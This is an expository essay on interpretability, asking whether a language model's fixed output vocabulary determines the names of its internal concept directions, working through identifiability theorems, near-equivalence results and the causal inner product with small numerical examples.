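# Whether a fixed token vocabulary anchors the labels of a language model's latent concepts

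## How a language model turns internal vectors into words

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Most tokens are words or pieces of words, and developers fix the list of them before training. The trained model outputs only probabilities over this list. To get from the text to those probabilities, it computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Their values result from training, and the vectors come without labels. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to label patterns in these numbers, such as one for French text and another for a female person.

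Because people can read tokens, a researcher can name an internal vector after the tokens it makes more likely. A vector that raises the probability of "queen", "lady" and "woman" would be named "female". Existing methods already build on this idea. *VASAE* (2026), for instance, names directions inside a model by tying them to its vocabulary. Whether a fixed vocabulary settles such names or only suggests them depends on several steps that are easy to confuse. The mechanics of a single prediction show where each step occurs.

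### From text to probabilities

Suppose the text so far is "Long live the". A tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. GPT-2-small, an early model that researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for the company's two open models. OpenAI's tokenizer uses byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours. Common words therefore end up as single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. Some of the 201,088 tokens only mark the format of a chat. In a vocabulary of this kind, "king" and "King" are separate entries with no built-in connection.

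The model then swaps each token number for a vector, the token embedding. This vector is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. For each position in the text, the stream is a running sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it, computes something, and "writes" by adding the result back in. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, which is how "Long live" can affect what happens at "the". The other layers, called MLPs, are small networks that work on each position separately. GPT-2-small has 12 layers and a stream 768 numbers wide; gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, has 36 layers and a width of 2,880, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification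 in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026).

At the position of "the", the stream begins with little more than the identity of that word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that by the final layer, the stream has become a vector that the model can turn into a prediction with a single multiplication. This vector is the context embedding, f(x), where x is the text so far. The model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds one vector g(y), the unembedding, for each token y. Each token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of f(x) and g(y), which the model computes by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

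Two details hide in this notation. Many models rescale the final vector before the multiplication, and f(x) here means the vector after rescaling. Some models also add a constant to each token's score, which Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, absorb by giving f(x) an extra entry that always equals 1. With that done, the probability of token y after text x is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

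where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y)) over every token in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. The name for this conversion of scores into probabilities is the softmax. To generate text, the program picks a token, appends it to x and runs the whole computation again.

The arithmetic is easier to see in a toy model with three tokens, vectors of two numbers, and invented values. Let the context embedding of "Long live the" be f(x) = (2, −1).

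| Token y | Unembedding g(y) | Logit f(x)·g(y) | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (3, 3) | 3 | 20.09 | 67% |
| queen | (2, 3) | 1 | 2.72 | 9% |
| King | (2, 2) | 2 | 7.39 | 24% |

For "king" the logit is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 3 = 3, and Z(x) is 30.19. Adding 10 to every logit would multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)), which is −2 here. Marconato and colleagues therefore subtract one arbitrarily chosen token's unembedding from every unembedding, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

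Elhage and colleagues warn against assuming that the unembedding simply reverses the embedding, so that scoring a vector against the vocabulary recovers the word it came from. Their simplest case is a transformer with no layers, in which each token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which. In their example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". Scoring the embedding of "Barack" would then bring up "Obama" rather than "Barack".

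### Directions and latent concepts

A direction is a line in the model's vector space along which some property supposedly varies. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change its direction, so the length doesn't indicate which property the vector represents. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction as encoding an attribute but not its strength.

Much of the interest in directions comes from a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that such regularities hold unevenly. One well-known set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark. Not every property lies along a line, either. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Even so, the number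 of new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025, by the survey's count.

Researchers hope to find latent concepts along these directions. A latent concept is a property that the model represents internally and uses, whether or not its output mentions it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formally define a concept as a hidden variable that is caused by the context and is a cause of the output. Their standard example is male⇒female. Changing its value changes "king" to "queen" or "man" to "woman" and leaves everything else about the output the same. They also assume that the output word determines the variable's value, so that "king" always means male. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the corresponding condition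 on vectors. A latent concept has a linear encoding in the unembeddings if the difference between the two unembeddings points the same way for every pair that differs only in that concept.

Park and colleagues looked for such directions in LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. For 26 of the 27 concepts they tested, differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. They then shifted the context embedding of "Long live the" by increasing amounts in the direction corresponding to male⇒female. Without a shift, "king" was the most probable next word and "queen" was fourth. At half the largest shift, "queen" was first, and at the largest, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". In a set of similar contexts,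 the shift raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the logit of "King" relative to "king".

### Four questions about one direction

To "fix" this direction can mean four different things, and a researcher who has managed one of them has not thereby managed the rest.

The phrase "the direction that raises 'queen' over 'king'" fits more than one vector, as the toy model shows. The dot product of f(x) with the difference u = g(queen) − g(king) = (−1, 0) gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Another vector, v = (−1, 1), can be added to f(x) to change those odds. Adding 3v turns f(x) into (−1, 2) and gives "king", "queen" and "King" logits of 3, 4 and 2. The probability of "queen" rises to 67%, and the ratio of the probabilities of "King" and "king" stays the same. Adding 3u instead turns f(x) into (−1, −1) and gives logits of −6, −5 and −4. This changes the odds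 of "queen" against "king" by the same amount, but makes "King" the most probable token.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that much published work fails to distinguish vectors that are added from vectors used for measuring. Computers store both in the same way, but they change differently when the coordinates of the space change. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, Park and colleagues had to multiply the measuring vector by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembeddings to convert it into a vector that could be added. A direction can be identified only by its relation to the other vectors in the same model, not by its coordinates alone. In the toy model, swapping the first and second entries of every vector leaves all the dot products and probabilities unchanged, so there is no point in asking what "the first coordinate" stands for.

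The effect of adding 3v on the outputs can be calculated without knowing any English. The dot products of 3v with the three unembeddings are 0 for "king", 3 for "queen" and 0 for "King". Sorting the tokens by dot product, from highest to lowest, gives the vector's token readout, which here puts "queen" first. At the final layer, adding 3v raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 3 regardless of the text x, because only the softmax comes afterwards.

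Labelling the direction means naming a concept, which requires English. A reader of the list would probably choose "female". But *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the pair "king" and "queen" fits other names equally well. It could illustrate a step from words starting with k to words starting with q, or from one playing card to its neighbour. Further pairs such as "man" and "woman" would count against both of these alternatives. The choice of name hardly arose in the LLaMA-2 experiment because Park and colleagues started with the label. They took most of their word pairs from a published set of analogies, already sorted by relation, and then looked for a direction that the pairs shared.

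Even if "female" is the right label for the vector, it could refer to a biological sex, a social role or a grammatical gender, and these do not always coincide. "Queen" can also mean a reigning monarch, the wife of a king, a chess piece or an insect. People could disagree about where the boundaries of these words lie without knowing anything about language models, and no measurement of the vector would settle the disagreement.

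### The anchoring argument

Anchoring means fixing an internal label by its relation to output tokens. The anchoring argument is an attempt to infer a direction's name from its effect. The effect can be computed, but it is not obvious that the name can. The argument's conclusion, that the fixed vocabulary determines the labels of a model's latent concepts, depends on four premises.

1. **Output tokens have meanings known independently of the model.** English speakers knew what "queen" meant before anyone trained a network on it. The mathematics contributes nothing here: Marconato and colleagues remark that the unembeddings of random strings such as "1fv0sywi" could, in principle, show the same parallel differences as those of real words. The premise would fail if tokens had no settled meaning by themselves, or if a model could use them in a way that departed from their ordinary meaning.

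2. **The output probabilities fix how final-layer vectors relate to tokens.** Two models that gave identical probabilities for every text, while their final-layer vectors stood in different relations to the tokens, would defeat this premise. How different such models can be is the subject of an identifiability theorem, a result about what the outputs allow one to infer about the inside.

3. **That relation carries back to earlier layers.** The softmax formula applies only to the vector immediately before the unembedding, as Lee and colleagues stress, so the earlier layers need an argument of their own or a method such as the Jacobian lens, which assigns each token a direction at every layer. What would defeat the premise is an earlier vector that matters to the computation but has no stable effect on any token, for example because the effect reverses from one context to the next.

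4. **A relation to tokens is enough to settle a concept name.** Two different concepts that raised the same tokens by the same amounts would defeat this, and so would a concept that no token or combination of tokens names.

If only the third premise failed, labels at the final layer would still be supported, but those at earlier layers would not. If the first or fourth failed, labels at every layer would be in doubt, even if we knew the vectors exactly.

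## What the output probabilities fix at the final layer

Suppose two language models share a vocabulary and give every token the same probability after every text, though their weights and numbers of layers may differ. The second premise of the anchoring argument is that their final-layer vectors must still stand in the same relation to the tokens. This follows from a few lines of algebra when the probabilities match exactly. Real models never match exactly, and it is much less clear how far the result extends to them.

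### From probabilities to dot products and back

Since only differences between logits affect the probabilities, one can subtract the unembedding of a reference token, y0, from every unembedding. Marconato and colleagues write g0(y) for the difference g(y) − g(y0), so that

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g0(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g0(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

The calculation also works in reverse, because the denominator cancels in the log-odds of y against y0:

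log( p(y | x) / p(y0 | x) ) = f(x)·g0(y)

The probabilities and these dot products therefore determine each other, and nothing else about the vectors affects the output.

Many different sets of vectors have the same dot products. Let M be an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, M^(−1), undoes its effect. Replace every context embedding f(x) with Mf(x), and every unembedding difference g0(y) with M^(−T)g0(y), where M^(−T) is the inverse of M with its rows and columns swapped. The new dot product is

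(Mf(x))·(M^(−T)g0(y)) = f(x)ᵀMᵀM^(−T)g0(y) = f(x)·g0(y)

because Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns swapped, cancels M^(−T). Every probability stays as it was. In GPT-2-small, M has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, and almost any choice of them gives another model with the same outputs.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens, with values invented for illustration. The reference token, "man", has unembedding (0, 0), and the context embedding is f(x) = (1, 2). If M has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the new context embedding is Mf(x) = (4, 2).

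| Token y | g0(y) before | g0(y) after | Logit in both models | Probability in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 3% |
| woman | (1, 0) | (½, −½) | 1 | 9% |
| king | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 24% |
| queen | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | 3 | 64% |

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are 1 in both models, but the geometry is different. The gender direction, from "man" to "woman", is (1, 0) in the first model and (½, −½) in the second. The royalty direction, from "man" to "king", is (0, 1) in both, so the angle between the two directions goes from 90 to 135 degrees. The distances from "woman" to "king" and from "man" to "queen" are both 1.41 in the first model, but 1.58 and 0.71 in the second. A researcher who had only the first model might conclude from the right angle that it represents gender and royalty as independent, but the second model behaves identically and doesn't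 support that conclusion.

Moving along a direction has the same effect in both models. Adding (1, 0) to the context embedding of the first model, or M(1, 0) = (2, 0) to that of the second, raises "woman" over "man" by 1 without changing "king" relative to "man". In both models, the token readout of the added vector, measured relative to "man", is 1 for "woman" and "queen" and 0 for "king", so the addition also raises "queen" over "king" by 1. Each direction's relation to the tokens is therefore fixed, although coordinates, lengths and angles can vary.

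An output-preserving relabelling reassigns latent concepts without changing any output. Swapping the gender and royalty entries of the context embedding alone would change the outputs, making "woman" more probable than "king". Swapping them in every vector preserves the outputs, as in the three-token model, but only moves the direction that raises "woman" and "queen" from the first coordinate to the second. The direction keeps its readout, so any name based on that readout would move with it.

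However, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) describe the same plane as gender and royalty. Every direction in the plane has its own token readout, so the readouts don't determine which pair is the natural one, or which directions are concepts and which are mixtures.

### Why one matrix accounts for every difference

Multiplying by M produces a second model with the same outputs. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under a mild condition, this is the only way to produce one. The second premise relies on this identifiability theorem.

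The proof uses log-odds again. Let d be the number of entries in each vector, and choose d pairs of tokens. Both models give the same log-odds for each pair, so the difference between the pair's unembeddings has the same dot product with the context embedding in both. Write the d difference vectors of the first model as the columns of a matrix L, and those of the second as the columns of L′. Then

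Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

and, if L is invertible,

f(x) = L^(−T)L′ᵀf′(x)

The matrix L^(−T)L′ᵀ does not depend on the text, so it converts the second model's context embeddings into the first model's for every text. In the toy example, the pairs "woman"/"man" and "king"/"man" make L the identity matrix, so the conversion matrix is L′ᵀ, where L′ has the columns (½, −½) and (0, 1). Multiplying L′ᵀ by the second model's context embedding (4, 2) gives the first model's, (1, 2).

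Inverting L requires d linearly independent difference vectors, a requirement that Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least d + 1 tokens, or 769 for GPT-2-small, whose vocabulary is far larger. Even with enough tokens, the differences could all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Roeder and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because unembeddings that start from random values have zero probability of lining up that way. Marconato and colleagues use a version of the condition that also requires the context embeddings to span all d dimensions.

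The theorem is about the vectors a model computes, not its weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not f(x). The proof doesn't depend on how a network computes f(x), so the two models can even have different architectures, but the theorem also implies nothing about the layers before the last.

Roeder and colleagues looked for evidence of this in four sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and measured how closely linear maps could align the vectors of each pair of models. The last-layer vectors aligned much better than those from three earlier layers. These results fit the theorem, although it does not strictly apply here because the four models have vectors of different widths and do not give identical probabilities.

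### Directions with no relation to any token

Marconato and colleagues removed the diversity condition and the requirement that the two models have vectors of the same width. Without diversity, the output probabilities can leave part of a context embedding undetermined. For example, add a third entry to the toy model's vectors. Let the unembeddings be (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which all lie in a plane, and let the context embedding be (1, 2, c). The four logits are 0, 1, 2 and 3 whatever c is.

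The value of c doesn't affect the output probabilities, so it could be 1 for texts that rhyme and 0 for all others, or a million times the number of commas. It could even vary from text to text with no pattern, and then no matrix would convert one model's context embeddings into another's. A model with only two entries per vector could leave c out and still give the same probabilities. The token readout of the direction (0, 0, 1) is a list of zeros, so the vocabulary provides no basis for naming it.

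This gap does little to weaken the anchoring argument at the final layer. Only the unembedding matrix takes f(x) as input, so an entry that doesn't change the matrix's output doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Since a latent concept is a property that the model uses, c is not a latent concept. This reasoning doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the layers after them can use a direction that would have no effect on the unembedding matrix's output.

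Context embeddings can also fail to span the whole space. If they vary only in their first and second entries, and the unembedding differences vary only in their first and third, then only the first entry contributes to any dot product. To cover all such cases, Marconato and colleagues define two subspaces, 𝓜 and 𝓝 (distinct from the matrix M). Let F be the span of the context embeddings and G the span of the unembedding differences. Projecting G perpendicularly onto F gives 𝓜, and projecting F perpendicularly onto G gives 𝓝. In the toy model, if the context embeddings, of which (1, 2, c) is one example, span all three dimensions, then 𝓜 and 𝓝 are both the plane of the first two entries.

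A context embedding contributes to the dot products only through its part in 𝓜, and an unembedding difference only through its part in 𝓝, so an equivalent model can stretch, bend or drop the rest. The subspaces 𝓜 and 𝓝 always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It is 2 in the example, although the vectors have three entries.

Marconato and colleagues' main theorem, Theorem 5, covers models of any width that share a vocabulary. Two such models give identical probabilities if and only if they have the same effective complexity and there are invertible linear maps, together preserving the dot products, that convert the 𝓜 and 𝓝 parts of one into those of the other. The probabilities therefore determine the effective complexity. If one team used vectors with three entries and another used vectors with 3,000, but their models gave identical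 probabilities, both would find the value 2. For two models with different vocabularies, Marconato and colleagues only conjecture a similar result for the tokens that both vocabularies contain.

### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Much of the evidence for directions in language models comes from linear patterns, such as parallel differences between word pairs. If two models could produce the same outputs when only one of them has such a pattern, the outputs would not determine whether a model has it.

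Parallel differences pass this test, but only within 𝓝. Marconato and colleagues show that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man" within 𝓝 exactly when one pair's log-odds are a constant multiple of the other's after every text. In the toy model the multiple is 1. Because the condition depends only on probabilities, it holds in all equivalent models or in none. It is hard to meet for words with several senses. A text about chess can raise "queen" over "king" without raising "woman" over "man", so the differences are probably roughly parallel at best. Equivalent models can differ outside 𝓝, so two differences that are fully parallel in one model need not be fully parallel in another.

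A similar result covers relations between a text and a question about it, such as "All roads lead to Rome" and "What is the written language?". A model represents the question linearly if a fixed matrix and a fixed offset turn the context embedding of any text into the context embedding of that text followed by the question, at least along the directions that separate the possible answers. If one model represents the question linearly, and the directions involved lie within 𝓜 and 𝓝, every equivalent model does too. In that case, if a linear probe (a simple classifier) can predict one model's answer from the context embedding of the text alone, a linear probe can do the same for every equivalent model.

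In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) have this property. They prompted each model to classify the tense of a sentence and recorded the probabilities of "past", "present" and "future". Then they trained a linear probe to reproduce these probabilities from the vector for the sentence without the prompt. At the final layer, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, was about 0.02 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. Truthfulness was also largely linear, while the results for language and subjectivity were weaker or depended on the model.

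A model can have the property even if its answers are wrong. Llama was poor at recognising subjective statements, yet probes on its middle layers could approximately recover its wrong answers. A model that gave the same answer to every text would pass trivially, so Valer and colleagues also computed a score to detect such cases. The gap between Llama and Gemma is consistent with the all-or-none theorem, because they give different probabilities and so are not equivalent.

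Angles and distances fail the test, as the toy model showed. So do the two-dimensional plots in which researchers often present parallel word pairs. Such plots usually keep only the directions along which the vectors vary most, so any large distortions outside 𝓜 and 𝓝 would dominate the plot and hide the pattern. Researchers do find the pattern, which suggests to Marconato and colleagues that trained models are a special subset of the models that the theorem allows. The developers may have chosen a width at which the diversity condition holds, or the architecture and training algorithm may favour some equivalent models over others. If the second explanation is right, real models have more structure in common than their outputs require, but the fixed vocabulary does not account for the extra structure.

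### Models that almost match

All of these theorems require two models to assign the same probability to every token after every text. Separately trained models do not meet this condition, even when they are trained on the same data. Models that converged on the probabilities of human text would also agree with each other, but Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why even sufficiently good models may not converge.

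The first reason is that vectors of a fixed width can express only some distributions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) calculates that, in an idealised case, a model needs context embeddings with at least 2k entries to be able to make any set of k tokens equally likely and rule out the rest. By that count, the 768 entries of GPT-2-small would be enough for sets of up to 384 tokens. The second reason is that an exponential is never zero. A softmax model gives some probability to every string, including strings that nobody would write, and it can bring a probability closer to zero only by making the differences between logits larger.

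Do almost equal probabilities at least imply almost equivalent vectors? That depends on how one measures "almost equal". Training in effect reduces the KL divergence between the data and the model. For a single text, the KL divergence between two models is

KL = Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) )

The KL divergence weights each token's term by p(y | x), so disagreements about improbable tokens add little to it. Suppose two models both give "king" a probability of 99.9%. One gives "queen" 0.09% and "emperor" 0.01%, and the other swaps these two values. The KL divergence is only about 0.002, but the log-odds of "queen" against "emperor" are 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other.

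Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have arbitrarily close output distributions and still have dissimilar representations. In the two-dimensional version of their construction, the unembeddings are vectors of equal length ρ that point in different directions. Each context embedding is closest in direction to the unembedding of its most probable token. The second model assigns the same vectors to the tokens in a different order, and the context embeddings move with their tokens. Tokens that were neighbours may now be far apart, and for some reorderings no matrix maps one arrangement to the other.

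As ρ grows, both models put nearly all the probability on the same token and the KL divergence between them goes to zero, but their context embeddings do not change. In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The linear similarity of the two models' context embeddings never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that a matrix converts one set into the other. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on training data with one right answer per input, even when no matrix converts one model's context embeddings into the other's.

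Nielsen and colleagues observed a milder form of this in image classifiers that they trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the vectors for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another between those for automobiles and horses. The two classifiers had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the KL divergence between the classifiers was above 1.1, so they were more alike in performance than in their probabilities. Their vectors also had only two entries to represent ten classes, a much tighter limit than in any language model.

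Larger networks seem to learn more similar vectors. On a synthetic task, Nielsen and colleagues found greater similarity between networks with layers 256 units wide than between networks with layers 16 units wide. Roeder and colleagues had already found that similarity increased with both network size and the amount of data. These trends don't guarantee similarity, but Nielsen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a different distance, which compares log-probabilities without giving less weight to improbable tokens. If that distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the vectors is at most 2dε, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Since the dissimilarity measure can't exceed about 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d), or about 0.00065 for vectors with 768 entries. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were not close enough for the bound to apply.

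*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same group, uses a simpler measure, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits. If this distance is small, the models' vectors are close to being linear transformations of each other. How close depends on the smallest singular value of the unembedding differences, which measures how strongly the differences between logits depend on the direction that affects them least. A direction with a weak but nonzero effect is therefore the hardest to determine from the outputs.

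A small KL divergence ensures a small logit distance only if neither model ever gives a token less than some minimum probability τ. Even then, the squared logit distance can be as much as 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. If τ is one in a billion, that factor is about 1.7 trillion. Training may also push models towards very small probabilities, where a small KL divergence does little to limit the logit distance. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work on linear models with fixed context embeddings. In these models, training matches the log-odds among tokens that can follow a text, but keeps widening the logit gap between those tokens and all the others.

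Nielsen and colleagues showed the consequences for concepts by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" on artificial images of birds. A linear classifier could read 33 attributes, such as crest colour, from the teacher's vectors. Students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities under KL divergence identified the class of bird at least as well as the teacher did, but a linear classifier could recover the attributes from their vectors only slightly better than chance. It recovered far more from students that learned to match the teacher's logits, and the better of the two kinds of logit-matching student came within 17 percentage points of the teacher. The experiments did not include language models, so the size of the effect in those models remains an open question.

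These cases are consistent with the exact theorem, because models that differ in these ways also differ in their outputs. The second CIFAR-10 classifier gave trucks a different set of runner-up classes from the first, and comparing the log-odds of improbable classes could have distinguished the two. Similarly, two language models with nearly the same outputs could have the same top few tokens in a context embedding's readout but a different order among the lower-ranked tokens. A label based on those lower ranks may not carry over from one model to the other. This problem does not arise within a single model whose weights are available, since multiplying a final-layer vector by W_U directly gives its relation to every token.

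## From a list of words to the name of a concept

The fourth premise of the anchoring argument is that the token readout of a direction determines the name of a concept. At the final layer of LLaMA-2, the readout is a list of about 32,000 numbers, one per token. A name such as "female" is more general than this list. It implies that "actress" will rise relative to "actor", even if nobody has looked up those two tokens. It also applies to "princess", which has no entry in the readout because LLaMA-2 splits it into "prin" and "cess".

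A name is therefore a guess about the words not yet read, and it can be wrong. If a readout starts with "queen", "lady" and "woman", the names "female" and "woman of high rank" both fit, but only "female" implies that "hen" will rise relative to "rooster". Reading further down the list rules out some names, but it is quicker to compare words that differ in only one respect. For example, if "queen" rises relative to "king", rank can't be the reason, because both have the same rank.

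### Pairs of words that differ in one respect

Park and colleagues build their definition of a concept on such comparisons. Two words that differ only in the concept, such as "man" and "woman", form a counterfactual pair, and the concept's direction, u, is the one that all its pairs' unembedding differences share. Two concepts are "causally separable" if their values can vary independently. Gender and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word can be both the French and the Russian version.

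The direction u measures the concept. Because g(queen) − g(king) is a positive multiple of u,

log( p(queen | x) / p(king | x) ) = α f(x)·u

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. For "woman" and "man", α may be different but u is the same. A linear probe trained on labelled texts can give a different vector. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, the probe might treat French as evidence of maleness. A direction built from word pairs does not pick up that correlation.

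To change the concept, one adds a second vector, v, to f(x). Adding v should raise "queen" relative to "king" without changing "roi" relative to "king". So v·u must be positive, and the dot product of v with the direction of every separable concept must be zero. In d dimensions, determining v up to its length takes d − 1 such concepts with independent directions. For LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, that would be 4,095 concepts. Whether a vector counts as changing only gender therefore depends on a long list of concepts it should leave unchanged, and nobody has such a list.

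### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles; the dot product is the usual one. Yao and colleagues prove that without an inner product, no rule that works in every coordinate system can convert a vector that measures a concept into a vector that changes the concept when added. The training objective doesn't supply an inner product, because the model's vectors can undergo any transformation M without changing the outputs. Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product that makes separable concepts perpendicular, and call it a causal inner product. They prove that if there are enough separable concepts, this inner product converts the vector that measures each concept into the vector that changes it.

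To estimate this inner product without the inventory, they make an assumption about the vocabulary. If one picks a token at random, learning that it is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, a natural choice is

⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)^(−1) w

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over all tokens. The choice is not unique. It leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle that favours this value.

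The two equivalent toy models with the tokens "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" show what the formula achieves.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender direction | (1, 0) | (½, −½) |
| Royalty direction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary angle between them | 90° | 135° |
| Cov(g)^(−1), by rows | (4, 0), (0, 4) | (20, 4), (4, 4) |
| Angle under the causal inner product | 90° | 90° |
| Vector that changes gender | (4, 0) | (8, 0) |

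The ordinary angle differs between the two models, but the causal angle stays the same because the covariance matrix changes along with the unembeddings. In both models, adding the vector in the last row raises "woman" over "man" by 4 and leaves "king" level with "man".

The right angle also depends on which words are in the vocabulary. Suppose we add a fifth token, "emperor", with the same unembedding as "king". Royal words are now mostly male, and the causal angle drops to about 80 degrees in both models. The vector that should change only gender now also raises "king" over "man", by a sixth as much as it raises "woman" over "man". Gender and royalty are as separable as before, and only the mix of tokens has changed. In a real model, that mix depends on which words the tokenizer happened to keep whole.

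### What the experiments found

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each, with 11 for male⇒female. ChatGPT-4 generated the word pairs for eight of the concepts, including all four that match one language with another. To test a pair, Park and colleagues computed the concept's direction from only the other pairs and compared the result with 100,000 random pairs of words. All but one of the concepts passed. A concept's name has to pass the same kind of test, because it must apply to words that were held back as well as to the words already seen.

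The French⇒Spanish direction also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male⇒female direction did not. The vectors for changing a concept had less clear-cut effects. After the largest shift towards "female", the most probable continuations of "The prince matured and eventually became the" were "queen", "woman", "lady", "wife" and "em", a fragment of words such as "emperor". Such a list reflects the context as well as the direction, since "em" was already second before the shift.

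Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but concepts with related meanings, such as different verb endings, were not. The ordinary dot product gave fairly similar results in LLaMA-2, but not in Gemma-2B, a newer model from Google.

The right angles are weaker evidence than they look. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are already close to perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about 1/64. Lee and colleagues describe later work which found that rescaling by the covariance can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular, with no separable concepts involved. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also challenges the conclusions Park and colleagues draw from the geometry. The departures from a right angle are harder to explain by chance, because nothing about random vectors would make German and Dutch overlap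 more than German and Italian.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrated on the departures. They estimated a direction for each of the 28 pairs formed from eight Germanic and Romance languages, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for most pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the remaining overlaps followed linguistic similarity. The Italian⇒Portuguese direction, for example, partly separated French from Spanish texts. Adding the vectors shifted the log-odds between words as expected but gave only limited control over the text the models then wrote. That result fits the definition, which concerns the choice between two next tokens, since a model can favour "roi" over "king" at one position and still continue in English.

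### Concepts without a suitable pair

The method needs a concept with two values and single-token words for each value. Truthfulness has no such words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* gives the example "The earth is flat", which is false although no single token in it makes it false. The paper replaces word pairs with pairs of contrasting prompts. It takes the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two prompts in each pair, scales the differences to a common length and adds them up. The label "truthful" then comes from whoever sorted the prompts, not from the token readout.

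Other concepts have words but no opposite. A text can be about an animal, but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to such concepts and estimates vectors for more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The concepts and their hierarchy come from WordNet, a database in which lexicographers had already grouped English words by meaning.

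Even when a word is a single token, other words can contain the same token. The French words "bas" and "est" are tokens in LLaMA-2, but the same tokens begin "basalt" and "estuary". Each token has one unembedding for both uses. Park and colleagues could drop words like "princess" from their pairs, but they had no way to fix the problem of shared tokens, which they report added a lot of noise.

### Why raising one token raises others

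The four-token model has no direction that means "woman" and nothing else. When logits are measured relative to that of "man", the logit of "queen" is always the sum of the logits of "woman" and "king", so anything that raises "woman" without changing "king" must also raise "queen".

Every model with more tokens than dimensions has constraints of this kind. In LLaMA-2, 32,000 tokens give 31,999 log-odds against a reference token, but a context embedding has only 4,096 numbers to set them. Any 4,096 independent log-odds therefore determine the other 27,903, so a readout always contains some entries that are determined by others.

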